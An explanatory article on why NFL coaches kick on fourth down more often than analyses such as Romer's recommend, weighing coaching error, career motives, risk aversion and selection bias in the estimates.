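# Mistake or hidden objective: why expert coaches depart from the calculated best choice

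## The fourth-down decision and the rival explanations of coaches' caution

Several times a game, the head coach of an American football team faces a fourth-down decision, which is whether to kick the ball or risk an ordinary play. Since the 1970s analysts have calculated which choice is better in each situation, and nearly all of them have concluded that coaches in the National Football League (NFL), the top professional league, kick too often. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) describes a near-universal consensus that teams were too conservative in the past. Coaches have since become bolder. There is much less agreement about why they kicked too often. Coaches may misjudge the odds, they may judge the odds correctly but want something besides winning, or the calculations may be wrong. Economists care about the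 answer because few people are as expert as these coaches, or as well paid to be right. Researchers who build AI systems that learn people's aims from their behaviour face the same puzzle, because a system that treats a person's mistake as something the person wanted will then pursue the wrong aim.

### What happens on fourth down

A football field is 100 yards long, with a goal line at each end. The team with the ball, the offense, tries to get it across the far goal line. This is a touchdown, which is worth six points, and the short kick that follows nearly always adds a seventh. The offense has four plays, called downs, to gain ten yards. If it succeeds, it starts again at first down, and if it fails, the other team takes over where the ball lies. "Fourth and 1" means fourth down with one yard still to gain.

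So on fourth down the offense has one play left, and three things it can do with it.

The team can punt, which means deliberately giving the ball to the opponent by kicking it far downfield. The opponent then usually starts a long way from scoring, but the punting team gives up any chance of scoring on its current possession. The NFL's *Football Terms*, a glossary for fans, describes the punting team as choosing to "play it safe".

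If the offense is close enough, it can try a field goal, a kick between two uprights behind the goal line, for three points. If the kick misses, the opponent gets the ball at the spot of the kick, seven or eight yards behind where the play began, or at the 20-yard line if the kick came from closer than that. Even a team that makes the kick has given up its chance at seven points.

The team can instead go for it, which means running an ordinary play. If the play succeeds, the team keeps the ball or scores a touchdown. If it fails, the opponent takes over on the spot, so the harm depends on field position. According to the economist David Romer's *Do Firms Maximize?* (2005), a punt from midfield leaves the opponent, on average, around its own 14-yard line, 86 yards from a touchdown. A failed attempt that gains nothing leaves it 50 yards away. A coach who goes for it at midfield therefore risks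 about 36 yards of field position for the chance to keep the ball. Near the opponent's goal line, the coach risks three almost certain points instead.

### Why coaches are a good test case

Romer studied football mainly to test a common assumption in economics, that firms make the choices that maximise their profits. Economists argue that competition ruins the firms that don't and gets their managers fired. The assumption is hard to check inside a large company, where decisions are complicated and the data are private. It is much easier to check on fourth down, because play-calling affects a team's profits almost entirely through winning, the same decision recurs often, and every rival can watch and copy. The records are also public. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, fitted their models to 600,825 plays from 4,101 games, all from a free database.

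The people choosing have every reason to get it right. Head coaches earned roughly $3 million a year on average in 2004, by Romer's count, and by January 2026 the two best-paid, Andy Reid and John Harbaugh, were each on a reported $20 million, according to Front Office Sports' *The Highest-Paid Head Coaches in the NFL* (2026). They also lose their jobs quickly. Romer put annual turnover above 20 percent. More recently ESPN (2026) counted ten head-coaching changes in a single offseason, in a league of 32 teams, and Maaddi (2026), in *Several coaches on the hot seat need major turnarounds*, found that 24 teams had changed coach since 2023. (Owners have been unusually patient this season: FanSided's *Temperature check on every NFL head coach’s seat entering December* (2026) had no firings to report through twelve weeks.)

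Quick dismissal complicates a test of competence, though. It should weed out coaches who choose badly, but it also gives every coach a reason to worry about how a failure will look, whether or not the choice was good.

### What "best" means

An analyst can call a choice too cautious only by comparing it with an objective, which is the decision-maker's goal expressed as a quantity to maximize. Football analysts have mostly used two objectives.

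Expected points are the average margin by which a team will outscore its opponent from the present situation onward. Virgil Carter and Robert Machol published early estimates in 1971, which Baumer and colleagues reproduce. With a first down about 95 yards from the goal line, a team's expected points were −1.2, because the opponent was then the likelier side to score next. About 5 yards out, the figure was 6.0. (Carter and Machol counted only the next score, as many later analysts do. Romer's version follows the game further.)

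Win probability is the estimated chance of winning the game from the present situation. Maximizing win probability and maximizing expected points mostly lead to the same decision early in a game, but they can lead to very different decisions late in a game. For example, a team may be two points behind with seconds left, two yards from the goal line. A field goal is close to certain and brings three points, while a try for a touchdown works about three times in seven and brings seven. Each is worth about three points on average, but the kick almost guarantees a win, while the try wins the game about 43 percent of the time. Most current analysts use win probability because teams want to win games rather than score as many points as possible.

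Here is how the calculation goes for one decision. Romer considers a team facing fourth and 1 between its opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, early in the game. That is an awkward distance, where a field goal is unlikely to succeed and a punt gains little ground. If the team punts, its chance of winning is about 51 percent. If it goes for it, it has a 64 percent chance of success, which would raise its chance of winning to 57 percent, and a 36 percent chance of failure, which would lower it to 47. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

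0.64 × 57 + 0.36 × 47 = 53.4 percent.

(Romer reports 53.3, presumably from unrounded inputs.) Going for it comes out 2.4 percentage points ahead, so it is the calculated optimum, the choice that a decision analysis finds best for a stated objective, given estimated probabilities. An analyst can be wrong about either the objective or the estimates.

In the seasons Romer studied, teams in this position went for it only about half the time.

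### Four explanations of the same punt

Suppose a coach in this position punts. The coach may be making a mistake, meaning a choice that serves the chooser's own objective worse than an available alternative because of a false belief or faulty reasoning. In that case, the coach wants only to win but underestimates the chance of gaining the yard. If Romer's other numbers hold, punting is correct for anyone who puts that chance below 40 percent, since 47 + 0.40 × 10 = 51. Believing the chance is 40 percent when it is 64 is a big error for a professional. Romer suggests it could happen because coaches rely more on experience and intuition than on formal analysis, and may mainly remember failed attempts.

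The coach may instead have a hidden objective, an aim that the analyst left out and that could make the punt the best choice. The obvious candidate is keeping one's job. Fans and reporters find results easier to judge than decisions, as CBS Sports' *The Monday After* observed when the college coach Dan Lanning took the blame for a loss in which Oregon failed on all three of its fourth-down attempts. A coach might know that an attempt has a 64 percent chance of success, but dread the blame for failing as much as some drop in win probability. The punt becomes this coach's best choice once that drop exceeds about 6.7 percentage points, which is the 2.4-point advantage of going for it divided by the 0.36 chance of failure. That much dread doesn't seem outlandish for a coach who may soon be fired.

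A dislike of risk is also a hidden objective, but it could justify the punt only if it applied to win probability, so that a coach weighed a fall in the chance of winning more heavily than an equal rise. Ordinary risk aversion can't justify it, because a game ends in a win or a loss, and a coach who hates losing, however intensely, should still pick whatever makes losing least likely. Going for it offers a 64 percent chance of gaining 6 percentage points of win probability and a 36 percent chance of losing 4. For the punt to be as good, a coach would have to count each percentage point lost about 2.7 times as much as each one gained. Romer rounds this to three and considers it very large. In *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023) assume that coaches' choices are optimal and estimate the attitude to risk that would make them so.

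The preference for safety may come from the fans or the owner rather than the coach. If fans dislike watching their team's chances collapse, and buy fewer tickets when it happens, then punting could maximise profits even if the team loses more games. If the owner dislikes these collapses, the owner is giving up some profit to avoid them.

Finally, the coach may be right and the analyst wrong. The 64 percent is a league average, and this coach knows his own team, which may have a weak offensive line or a very good punter. The models also disagree. Brill and colleagues look at a 2023 play in which the New England Patriots, four points behind in the third quarter, faced fourth and 3 from 17 yards out. The analyst Ben Baldwin's model put the advantage of going for it over a field goal at 3.6 percentage points, while their own model put it at 1.1. Both favour going for it, but a small factor missing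 from the model could reverse a 1.1-point advantage. Brill and colleagues estimate, from how coaches usually behave, that 85 percent would have kicked.

Coaches' own explanations do not settle much. Brian Kelly, then coaching Louisiana State University's team, told CBS Sports' *No punt intended* that statistical advice is good to have but that a coach still has to be "intuitive". A coach could say this because he has real extra information or because he is explaining away an error. In the same interview, Kelly called one failed attempt the wrong decision, though failure by itself is no evidence that the decision was wrong.

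### What would tell the explanations apart

A single punt fits all four stories. They do make different predictions about what happens when something in the coach's situation changes.

| Explanation | Information improves | Job security changes | The coach sees the cost of kicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach errs | Choices move toward the calculated optimum | No change | Switches, once convinced |
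| The coach protects a career | Little change, unless owners and fans learn too | Choices change; threatened coaches kick more if failed attempts draw the blame | Keeps kicking while the blame stays the same |
| The coach, owner or fans dislike risk | No change | No change, if the taste is the coach's own | Accepts the cost and keeps kicking |
| The analyst's optimum is wrong | The calculation moves toward what coaches do | No change | Disputes the figure |

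The information column rests on Romer's argument that caution will persist if it comes from preferences about risk, whereas better data and analysis should gradually reduce it if it comes from imperfect reasoning. Fourth-down attempts have risen a great deal, but this is weaker evidence of error than it appears, because fans and owners can learn too. Baldwin has posted more than 11,000 fourth-down recommendations on the social network X, where anyone can read them. Once the public knows that a punt was the wrong call, punting can get a coach blamed, and a coach who cares only about keeping his job will start going for it.

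Job security offers a better test of career motives. *Decision-making on the hot seat and the short list* (2018) found that college football coaches who were more likely to be fired went for it on fourth down less often, while those more likely to be promoted did so more often. The direction of this effect was not obvious in advance, because a coach who is certain to be fired has little left to protect and might as well gamble. Some of the caution could still be a mistake, since frightened people may also think less clearly.

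The last column follows from the definitions. Someone who has made a mistake should want to correct it after seeing how much they lose by it, while someone with an unusual objective should not want to change their choice. But a coach who hears the figure and punts anyway may simply not believe it.

Several of the explanations can be true together, and one can cause or sustain another. Romer points out that if coaches who depart from standard practice suffer more for failing than they gain from succeeding, standard practice will sustain itself, whatever it is. Herding of this kind doesn't explain why the custom was cautious to begin with, but an old misjudgement could have set it, and fear of dismissal could have kept coaches following it long after they knew better. A general dislike of risk, which is a sensible preference elsewhere in life, could also lead a coach to misjudge the odds.

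The career motive needs separate treatment because whether a coach who punts to stay employed is making a mistake depends on whose objective is meant. The coach has a real preference and is acting on it competently, but the team has a different aim, and the punt lowers its chances of winning. Economists call this an agency problem, in which a person hired to act for others has room to pursue their own ends. Teaching this coach the odds would not get the owner more wins. The owner would have to promise not to fire people over failed fourth downs, and the coach would have to believe it.

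## Romer's calculation of the best choice and his checks on it

Virgil Carter, a quarterback for the Chicago Bears and later the Cincinnati Bengals, did the earliest version of this calculation. He studied for a business degree at Northwestern University in the off-season. Slate recounts that he spent five or six months putting half of the 1969 season onto 8,373 punch cards, one for each play. Each query then took the university's mainframe 15 or 20 minutes. His wife Judy coded the plays, according to Sports Illustrated's *Handy Pair of Brainy Bengals* (1972).

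Carter and his professor, Robert Machol, used the cards to estimate how many points a first down is worth in each part of the field. In *Operations Research on Football*, Carter and Machol (1971) report that they found nothing for coaches to correct in most of their analyses, and that good strategies seemed to have evolved by intuition. The exception was fourth and goal, meaning fourth down with the goal line as the target, where teams routinely kicked a field goal. Coaches were ignoring that a failed run leaves the opponent a yard or two from its own goal line, where having the ball is worth minus one to minus two points.

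Carter and Machol guessed that a run would score perhaps 20 or 30 percent of the time. At 25 percent, with a touchdown worth 7 points and the opponent's bad position worth 1.25, the run comes to

0.25 × 7 + 0.75 × 1.25 = 2.7 points,

which is slightly less than a near-certain field goal. But a team that scores must then kick the ball off to its opponent, and this has a cost. The team that kicks a field goal nearly always pays it, while the team that runs pays it only when it scores. Carter and Machol knew the cost existed and thought it tipped the balance toward running, but they hadn't estimated it.

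Carter and Machol (1978), in *Optimal Strategies on Fourth Down*, extended the criticism to field goals kicked when a team needed only a short gain for a first down. Carter doesn't seem to have urged his own coach to act on any of this. He told Sports Illustrated that his numbers were averages that didn't account for particular players, and that a coach would have to adjust them to the team. Later defenders of coaches made much the same argument.

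### Putting a value on every first down

Romer took up the question after hearing radio commentators say that a team two yards from the goal line should obviously take the three points. It wasn't obvious to him, he told The New York Times in *Strategies on Fourth Down, From a Mathematical Point of View* (2002). He set out a first version of his study in a 2002 working paper, *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?*, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published the finished study in 2006.

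The working paper's title refers to the Bellman equation, the central tool of dynamic programming, a method for valuing actions whose effects run far into the future. The equation values a position by adding the value of what happens next to the value of the position that results. Romer applied it to the first quarters of 732 regular-season games from 1998, 1999 and 2000. He used only first quarters because teams late in a game no longer value points for their own sake, and a first down near the end of a half may be worth little because time is about to run out. The end of the first quarter does not cause this problem, since play resumes from the same spot.

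He sorted the action into 101 situations. Ninety-nine are first downs, one for each yard line. The other two are kickoffs: the ordinary one that starts the game and follows a score, and the kick that follows a safety (a rare two-point score for stopping the offense behind its own goal line). Each situation has a value V, which is the number of points by which the team with the ball will outscore its opponent from then on, on average, if the two teams are average and evenly matched. The values depend on one another:

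V(now) = average of [P + B × V(next)]

P is the net points that the team with the ball scores before the next situation arises. V(next) is the value of that next situation to whichever team then has the ball. B is +1 if the same team still has it and −1 if the opponent does. Suppose a team with a first down at midfield gains no yards and punts, and the opponent starts on its own 15-yard line. P is 0 because nobody has scored, and B is −1 because the opponent has the ball, so the outcome for the punting team is minus the value to the opponent of a first down on its own 15.

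Although the values depend on one another, they can be found by repeated averaging. The first round sets all 101 values to zero and, for each situation, averages what actually happened by the next one, which credits only the points that came immediately. The second round puts the new values into the equation and averages again, which brings in points from one step further on. After enough rounds, the values stop changing. Romer instead used a regression technique called instrumental variables, which he notes gives identical numbers. Spread over 101 types, the 11,112 first-quarter situations provide few examples of each, and the raw estimates sometimes showed a first down losing value as a team got closer to scoring. He therefore required the values to change smoothly along the field.

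Romer estimated that a first down on a team's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points. The value reaches zero at about the 15 and then rises by roughly a point every 18 yards. Receiving a kickoff is worth 0.6 points, about the same as a first down on one's own 27. Carter and Machol lacked this value for the kickoff. Because the scoring team then kicks off, a field goal is worth a net 2.4 points rather than 3, and a touchdown about 6.4 rather than 7.

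### Kicking against going for it

Romer could easily estimate the value of a kick because teams kick often. He averaged the results of 2,560 first-quarter kicks by field position. Between a team's own 10-yard line and midfield, kicking is worth about 2.1 points more than handing over the ball, the equivalent of a 38-yard punt. The advantage shrinks to 1.5 points around the opponent's 33, an awkward distance for both punts and field goals.

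Valuing an attempt was harder because teams went for it only 118 times in all those first quarters, usually with very little distance to gain. Romer therefore used his 4,733 third-down plays and worked out what each would have been worth on fourth down. If a play fell short of a first down, he counted it as giving the opponent the ball on the spot. Away from the opponent's goal line, teams succeeded on third down 64 percent of the time with one yard to go, 44 percent with five and 34 percent with ten. The chance of success falls quite slowly with distance, which explains some of his more surprising advice.

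Romer calculated that a team in its own half should go for it when it needs about four yards or less. The limit rises past midfield, where kicking achieves little, and reaches almost ten yards at the opponent's 33. It drops to four yards at the 21, where field goals are easier. Within five yards of the goal line, going for it is always better on average.

The midfield advice makes sense even without the equation. With three or four yards to go, an attempt works about half the time, so each team is about equally likely to end up with a first down near midfield. The play also gains about six yards on average, which gives the team that tried it a slight advantage. Punting gives neither team much of an advantage, because the opponent starts at about its own 14, where having the ball is worth roughly nothing, so going for it is slightly better.

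Coaches did something very different. Of the 1,068 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, teams kicked on 959, or 90 percent. On the 1,604 where kicking was better, they went for it 9 times. If coaches were merely imprecise, they would have erred in both directions. (An analysis by Yam and Lopez in 2019, which used win probability instead of points, also found teams too conservative, as Baumer and colleagues note.)

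### Fourth and goal on the 2

The radio commentators' case was one of the clearest. From the 2-yard line, a field goal is nearly certain and a try for a touchdown works about three times in seven, so both are worth three immediate points on average. Early in the game, the situation each choice leads to also matters.

After a field goal, the scoring team kicks off, at a cost of 0.6 points. After a failed try, the opponent has the ball on its own 2-yard line, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that just failed. With the 45 percent success rate that Romer uses in his fuller treatment of the case, the comparison is:

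Field goal: 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 points

Try: 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5 = 3.7 points

Each extra point early in a game adds about 2.3 percentage points to the chance of winning, so the 1.3-point advantage raises that chance by about 3 percentage points, which is a lot for a single play.

The result also doesn't depend on getting the success rate exactly right. Compared with the field goal, a touchdown gains 4.0 points and a failed try loses 0.9. The try is therefore better whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.9 / (4.0 + 0.9), or 18 percent. The true rate could be half of Romer's estimate and the try would still be better. Teams faced this position nine times in his sample and kicked a field goal every time.

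### Could the coaches have known better?

A gap this large invites the suspicion that the calculation left something out. Romer tested several candidates.

Points may not all be equally useful for winning. If an early three-point lead were usually enough to win, the extra points from a touchdown would matter less, and coaches would be right to take the sure field goal. Final scores are not a direct test of this, because late in a game teams choose plays based on the score. For example, a team that trails by two will try for a field goal, and a team that leads by one will try to run out the clock.

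Romer constructed artificial games to estimate how extra points change a team's chance of winning. He sorted real games into ten groups by how strongly bookmakers had favoured one side. Within each group he added together the first-half scores of every pair of games, reasoning that teams adjust relatively little to the score before half-time. This gave him 26,718 synthetic final scores. Three additional points raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and seven raised it by 16.2, which is 2.40 times as much, although seven is only 2.33 times three. If anything, a coach who wants to win should value a touchdown slightly more than its points suggest.

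Romer also checked teams that were behind, since a trailing team should welcome risk. He looked at 3,065 fourth downs from the second quarter onward in which the team with the ball trailed by at least four points but could still plausibly win. According to his first-quarter figures, the teams should have gone for it 1,147 times, and they did so 596 times. Those figures are only a rough guide to later play, but a trailing team that wanted to win should have gone for it even more often than they imply.

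Romer's use of third-down plays raises a more technical worry. A long gain is worth relatively more on third down than on fourth, so both sides may play differently. For a team on its own 30 with two yards to go, a 15-yard gain is worth 1.4 times as much as a two-yard gain on third down and 1.2 times as much on fourth. Romer thought this difference too small to matter much. He also compared his predictions with 1,338 real fourth-down attempts from all four quarters, leaving out the last two minutes of each half, and found an average difference of 0.006 points. After he adjusted for the score and for which team the bookmakers had favoured, the attempts did slightly worse than predicted, equivalent to a success rate one percentage point lower. Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)*, reanalysed the same games and also found that real attempts roughly match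 third-down plays, though his game-theoretic model of how defenses respond gave much lower success rates.

In their own half of the field, teams faced 512 fourth downs on which going for it was better on average, and they went for it 7 times. Coaches may know things about the day and their own team that the averages leave out, and Romer agreed that no coach should follow his recommendations mechanically. But such knowledge should favour an attempt on some occasions and a kick on others. To justify going for it so rarely, coaches would need to have known that their prospects were considerably worse than average almost every time.

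Romer adds that if coaches were picking out the few very good opportunities, their attempts should succeed far more often than average, and they don't. This argument is weaker than it looks because teams also go for it when they are desperate, and poor results from those attempts could hide good results from well-chosen ones. His adjustments for the score and the betting odds only partly solve this problem. The 7 attempts out of 512 are harder to dismiss.

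Coaches also talk about momentum. A failed attempt might deflate a team and lift its opponent, doing more damage than the lost field position. People who make this argument tend to overlook that a successful attempt might do the reverse. Failed fourth downs were too rare to study alone, so Romer collected 636 very bad plays, including turnovers, blocked punts and missed field goals, along with 628 touchdowns. He then checked whether the teams did better or worse than expected over the next three situations, and found no sign of momentum. The largest effect was statistically insignificant and in the opposite direction, with teams doing slightly better than average just after a very bad play. Carter had found much the same three decades earlier. Sports Illustrated reported that a team's chance of a touchdown from a given spot didn't depend on how it had got there.

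Romer also worried about selection bias in the values, because good teams have more first downs near the opponent's goal line. He dropped the third of games that bookmakers considered most uneven and re-estimated everything. Outside a team's own 1- and 2-yard lines, no value changed by more than 0.08 points.

These checks make it hard to attribute the whole pattern to any one omission that Romer considered. Individual recommendations may still be unreliable. Later statisticians, including Brill and colleagues, have argued that analysts overlook how uncertain such estimates are. That criticism applies much more to a close call at midfield than to fourth and goal on the 2-yard line.

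### Why disliking risk is not enough

Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the kicking, because a game has only two outcomes, and a little algebra makes the point exact. Let U(win) and U(loss) stand for how much a coach values each result, and let p be the chance of winning. The coach's expected satisfaction is

p × U(win) + (1 − p) × U(loss) = U(loss) + p × [U(win) − U(loss)].

The bracket is positive for anyone who would rather win than lose, so a higher p is always better. A coach who finds losing ten times as painful makes the same choices, because the bracket is larger but still positive. Risk aversion matters with money because money comes in many amounts, and a person can sensibly prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $110 or nothing. A coach has no such middle option, because a football game ends in a win or a loss, apart from the occasional tie.

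That leaves risk aversion over win probability. In Romer's fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, a successful attempt adds 6 percentage points to the punt's 51 percent chance of winning, and a failed one takes away 4. If the coach multiplies losses by some weight w, the two choices are equally attractive when

0.64 × 6 = w × 0.36 × 4,

which is where the weight of about 2.7 comes from. Romer's less rounded break-even chance of success for this play is 39 percent. Dividing the actual odds of success (64 to 36) by the break-even odds (39 to 61) gives the same weight by another route, and it comes to 2.8, a little closer to his "roughly three".

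The same division applies to the other two plays Romer singles out. The last column here follows from his estimates if we treat each attempt as a simple success or failure.

| Situation | Break-even chance of success | Actual chance | What teams did | Weight on losses needed to justify kicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth and 1, opponent's 35 to 40 | 39% | 64% | Kicked about half the time | 2.8 |
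| Fourth and goal on the 2 | 18% | 45% | Kicked 9 times out of 9 | 3.7 |
| Fourth and goal on the 1 | 16% | 62% | Kicked about half the time | 8.6 |

A stable dislike of risk fits these rows badly. A coach would kick from the 2-yard line only if he weighted losses at least 3.7 times as heavily as gains, and a coach that cautious should also kick on the fourth and 1, where a weight of 2.8 is enough. Yet teams always kicked from the 2-yard line and kicked only half the time on the fourth and 1. Nine kicks is a small sample, and coaches may feel differently about a field goal than about a punt because a field goal scores points, but that preference would be something other than risk aversion. Kicking from the 1-yard line would require a coach to count a lost percentage point in the chance of winning more than eight times as heavily as a gained one, which would be a very odd preference.

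The two-outcome argument also assumes that all losses are equally bad, and it takes much less to overturn the argument by relaxing this assumption. According to The New York Times, Romer raised the possibility in his working paper that losing after a failed gamble is worse than losing after playing it safe, which would make three outcomes instead of two. On the fourth and 1, the chance of failing and then losing the game is 0.36 × 0.53, or about 19 percent. Going for it adds 2.4 percentage points to the chance of winning. The punt therefore becomes the better choice once a loss after a failed gamble is worse than an ordinary loss by 2.4/19, or about an eighth, of the difference between winning and losing.

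Two different preferences would justify the same punt. A coach might weight drops in win probability three times as heavily as gains, which sounds extreme, or might treat a lost game as an eighth worse if people will blame the coach for it, which sounds quite ordinary. The large weight that Romer calculates is therefore evidence against one hidden objective, a distaste for swings in win probability, but it shouldn't make anyone confident that coaches have no hidden objective at all.

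### The explanations Romer left standing

Romer considered some further explanations and thought them insufficient. One was that coaches were following habits from a time when offenses were weaker and kicking made more sense. But Carter and Machol had already found teams too cautious in the 1970s, so coaches would have had to adapt extraordinarily slowly. Another was that coaches put too much weight on scoring soon. That could help explain the field goals but not punts from midfield, which score nothing.

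This left Romer with two possible explanations. Either coaches had a hidden objective, such as a dislike of swings in win probability, or they were making a mistake. Even experts this well paid could be mistaken, because coaching draws on many skills and a coach can succeed without knowing statistics. A coach without statistical training would also have little reason to suspect that it could help. Romer had some sympathy with coaches who ignored him. He told The New York Times that if a football coach called him with a new way to fix Social Security, his first reaction would be that the coach wasn't qualified to talk about it.

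He did not claim to know which possibility was right. Laboratory experiments had often found people to be too cautious, but those results were ambiguous in the same way, since a subject who turns down a good gamble may dislike the uncertainty or may be using a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. He expected to learn more from how football strategy developed in the future.

Teams lost surprisingly little through this caution. In an average first quarter, each team kicked 0.66 times when it should have gone for it, and gave up 0.35 points each time. That comes to about 0.23 points a game, or half a percentage point of win probability. Romer multiplied by four to cover the whole game and got 2.1 percentage points, which over a 16-game season is 0.34 wins, or slightly more than one extra win every three seasons. Because he had studied only one kind of decision, he conceded that he might have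 found a clear but isolated failure.

An effect of this size is worth having, and a team might spend a good deal to get it by other means, but it is nearly impossible to detect from experience. A coach who started making every fourth-down decision correctly would probably see no difference in the team's record for years, and teams were replacing more than a fifth of their coaches every year.

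## Whether the calculated optimum is itself wrong

Romer calculated that coaches lose about one win every three seasons by departing from the calculated best choice. A loss that small could disappear if the estimates behind it were slightly off, so perhaps the coaches are right.

Coaches know things that the public data leave out, such as who is injured, which play they would call and how the defense has been lining up against it. The choice of play can matter a lot. Brill and colleagues point out that the Philadelphia Eagles' "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward, succeeds far more often than the average play on fourth and 1. The 4th Down Bot, a New York Times program that publicly graded fourth-down decisions, took none of this into account. One of the people behind it told WBUR (2014), a Boston radio station, that the bot was "always imagining an average offense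 against an average defense", but that this flaw had become too convenient an excuse.

Pro Football Network's *Former Cowboys Head Coach, Ex-NFL QB Rip Analytics Movement* makes the same complaint about Sean Payton, the Denver Broncos' coach, who followed the model in a game against New England. Payton knew that snow was on the way, that his backup quarterback was making his first start of the season, and that his defense had held New England to 11 yards or fewer on every drive. The snow and the quarterback are good reasons to kick. The defense is a weaker one, because it also makes a failed attempt less costly. (The article's other example is two catchable passes that a Detroit receiver dropped on fourth down, but no coach could have known about those in advance either.)

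Romer's objection, that such knowledge can't count against going for it nearly every time, still stands. Coaches also show little sign of using even the simplest information about how two teams compare. Before each game, bookmakers publish a point spread, their forecast of the winning margin. Brill and colleagues modelled 94,786 fourth-down decisions and found that the spread had almost no effect on what coaches did, although by their calculations it should have some. For instance, favourites should sometimes be bolder late in a close game. A coach might respond to a particular match-up that the spread doesn't reflect, but it would be odd to do that while ignoring the teams' overall strength.

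Some charts leave out basic information such as the score. Ruscio and Guiliano (2021), in *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions*, tested Romer's chart and the bot's, which use only field position and distance, on 72,968 fourth downs from 2001 to 2019. Both charts favoured going for it about 40 percent of the time, while coaches did so 13 percent of the time, but following either chart would have left teams' estimated chances of winning about the same. The test is a little unfair to Romer, whose calculation was for the early part of a game. When Ruscio and Guiliano fitted a fuller model, with the score, the time left, the weather and the point spread, it favoured going for it on 31 percent of plays, still more than twice the coaches' rate.

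Teams whose choices matched the fuller model won many more games, but that is weak evidence that its recommendations are right. A team with a comfortable lead should usually kick, and usually does, so winning teams will tend to match the model whether or not its recommendations helped them win. The model's estimates also come from comparing teams that went for it with teams that kicked, and those teams may differ in ways that nobody recorded.

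### Teams that try and teams that kick

Suppose that 100 teams face fourth and 2, and that going for it is worthwhile only if it works more than half the time. Fifty of them have a good match-up and would succeed 70 percent of the time. The other fifty have a bad one and would succeed 40 percent of the time. The coaches can tell which is which, but the analyst can't. Forty of the well-matched teams go for it, along with ten of the others, and their success rate is

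(40 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.40) / 50 = 64 percent.

The analyst sees 64 percent and concludes that the fifty teams that kicked should have gone for it too. But if they had, they would have succeeded only

(10 × 0.70 + 40 × 0.40) / 50 = 46 percent

of the time. As a group they were right to kick, and the analyst has mistaken good judgement for timidity. This is selection bias, a distortion that arises because the cases in which teams tried an option differ from those in which they didn't.

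The bias can also make going for it look worse than it is, because teams losing late in a game have to go for it, and they tend to be weaker. *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think* (Brill and Wyner, 2024) found that bookmakers had rated the teams that went for it on fourth and 5 as 1.7-point underdogs on average. Those teams succeeded 42.7 percent of the time. Adjusting for team strength raised the estimate to 43.7 percent for evenly matched teams, so the bias was small in this case.

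Brill and Wyner had looked into this because their model's figure seemed too high. They would have guessed about a third, and nine members of Brill's fantasy football league guessed 36 percent on average. None of these people were coaches, but if coaches have the same intuition, then the coaches, rather than the model, have the wrong figure for fourth and 5.

*Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making* (Daly-Grafstein, 2023) makes a more formal correction, covering the 2014 to 2021 seasons. It uses a version of the Heckman selection model, which estimates two equations together. One predicts whether a team goes for it, and the other predicts whether the attempt succeeds. Each equation has an error term for everything missing from the data, and the model estimates the correlation between the two terms. If the correlation is positive, the unrecorded factors that make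 a coach more likely to go for it also make the attempt more likely to succeed. In that case, a team that kicked when its recorded situation favoured an attempt probably had a worse chance of success than it seemed to have.

Daly-Grafstein found a positive correlation when teams had a real choice and a negative one when the game situation forced them to try. Success rates taken only from actual attempts are therefore too high on fourth and short and too low on fourth and long. This partly defends coaches who kick on fourth and short, where the analysts' advice had seemed most reliable. Adams had earlier fitted a simpler selection model to the seasons Romer studied and found a correlation of −0.04, indistinguishable from zero. But he assumed a single correlation for all attempts, so the two opposite effects may have cancelled out.

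If coaches had been picking out their best opportunities, their success rate should have fallen as they tried more often, but it rose. According to Fox Sports, teams facing fourth and 1 in the opponent's half went for it 70 percent of the time in 2014 and succeeded on 64 percent of those attempts. In 2024 they went for it 88 percent of the time and succeeded on 72 percent. This is weaker evidence against selection than it looks, because teams must also have got better at the play, and that improvement could be hiding some selection. Per hundred such situations, they made 18 more attempts and had between 18 and 19 more successes, so even if every extra attempt had worked, that wouldn't quite account for the change.

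This problem affects Romer's third-down success rates less, because nearly every team runs an ordinary play on third down. Using them for fourth down also seems reasonable, since Brill and Wyner found that teams succeeded on 43.4 percent of plays on third and 5, very close to the fourth-down rate.

Selection also affects estimates of what a field position is worth. *Moving from Machine Learning to Statistics* (Brill, Yee and colleagues, 2024) found that teams favoured by more than three points run 32 percent of all plays, while underdogs by more than three run 26 percent. The favourites also score 0.7 more points per possession. A model that ignores team strength therefore overstates the expected points of an average offense. It isn't obvious how correcting this would change fourth-down advice, because if possession is worth less than analysts think, a successful attempt gains less but a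 failed one also gives less away.

### Matching, and the problem of the rounded yard

In a 2019 study of 13 seasons, Derrick Yam and Michael Lopez tried to remove selection bias by comparing similar teams. They used only situations in which the 4th Down Bot recommended going for it. From 17 recorded facts, such as field position, score and time remaining, they estimated each team's probability of going for it, known as a propensity score. They then paired teams that kicked with teams that had a similar propensity score but went for it, and compared how each team's win probability changed.

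According to Ruscio and Guiliano, win probability fell by about one percentage point on average after a kick and rose by about one point after an attempt. Results varied much more after attempts. Yam and Lopez estimated that excessive caution reduced the average team's wins by about 0.4 per season, which is close to Romer's figure even though they used a very different method.

The estimate depends on strong assumptions, including that the 17 facts cover everything that affects both the coach's choice and the result, and that defenses would keep playing the same way if attempts became common. Yam acknowledged in Inside Science's *Math to Football Coaches* (2017) that defenses might adapt, which would shrink the benefit. He also left penalties out of the early version of the study.

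Lopez himself then showed that the first assumption was false. The league's records give the distance on fourth down in whole yards, and anything under two yards counts as one. As Sandholtz and colleagues point out, a team with two inches to go and a team with 71 inches to go both appear in the data as fourth and 1, although a coach can see the difference.

Since 2016 the league has put tracking chips in players' shoulder pads and in the ball. Lopez (2019), in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior*, used the tracking data to measure the true distances to a first down for 2017 to 2019. On fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically had 0.70 yards to gain, while teams that kicked had 0.98. With only inches to go, teams went for it about 70 percent of the time and succeeded on 79 percent of those attempts. At the long end of fourth and 1, they went for it about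 30 percent of the time and succeeded on about 55 percent.

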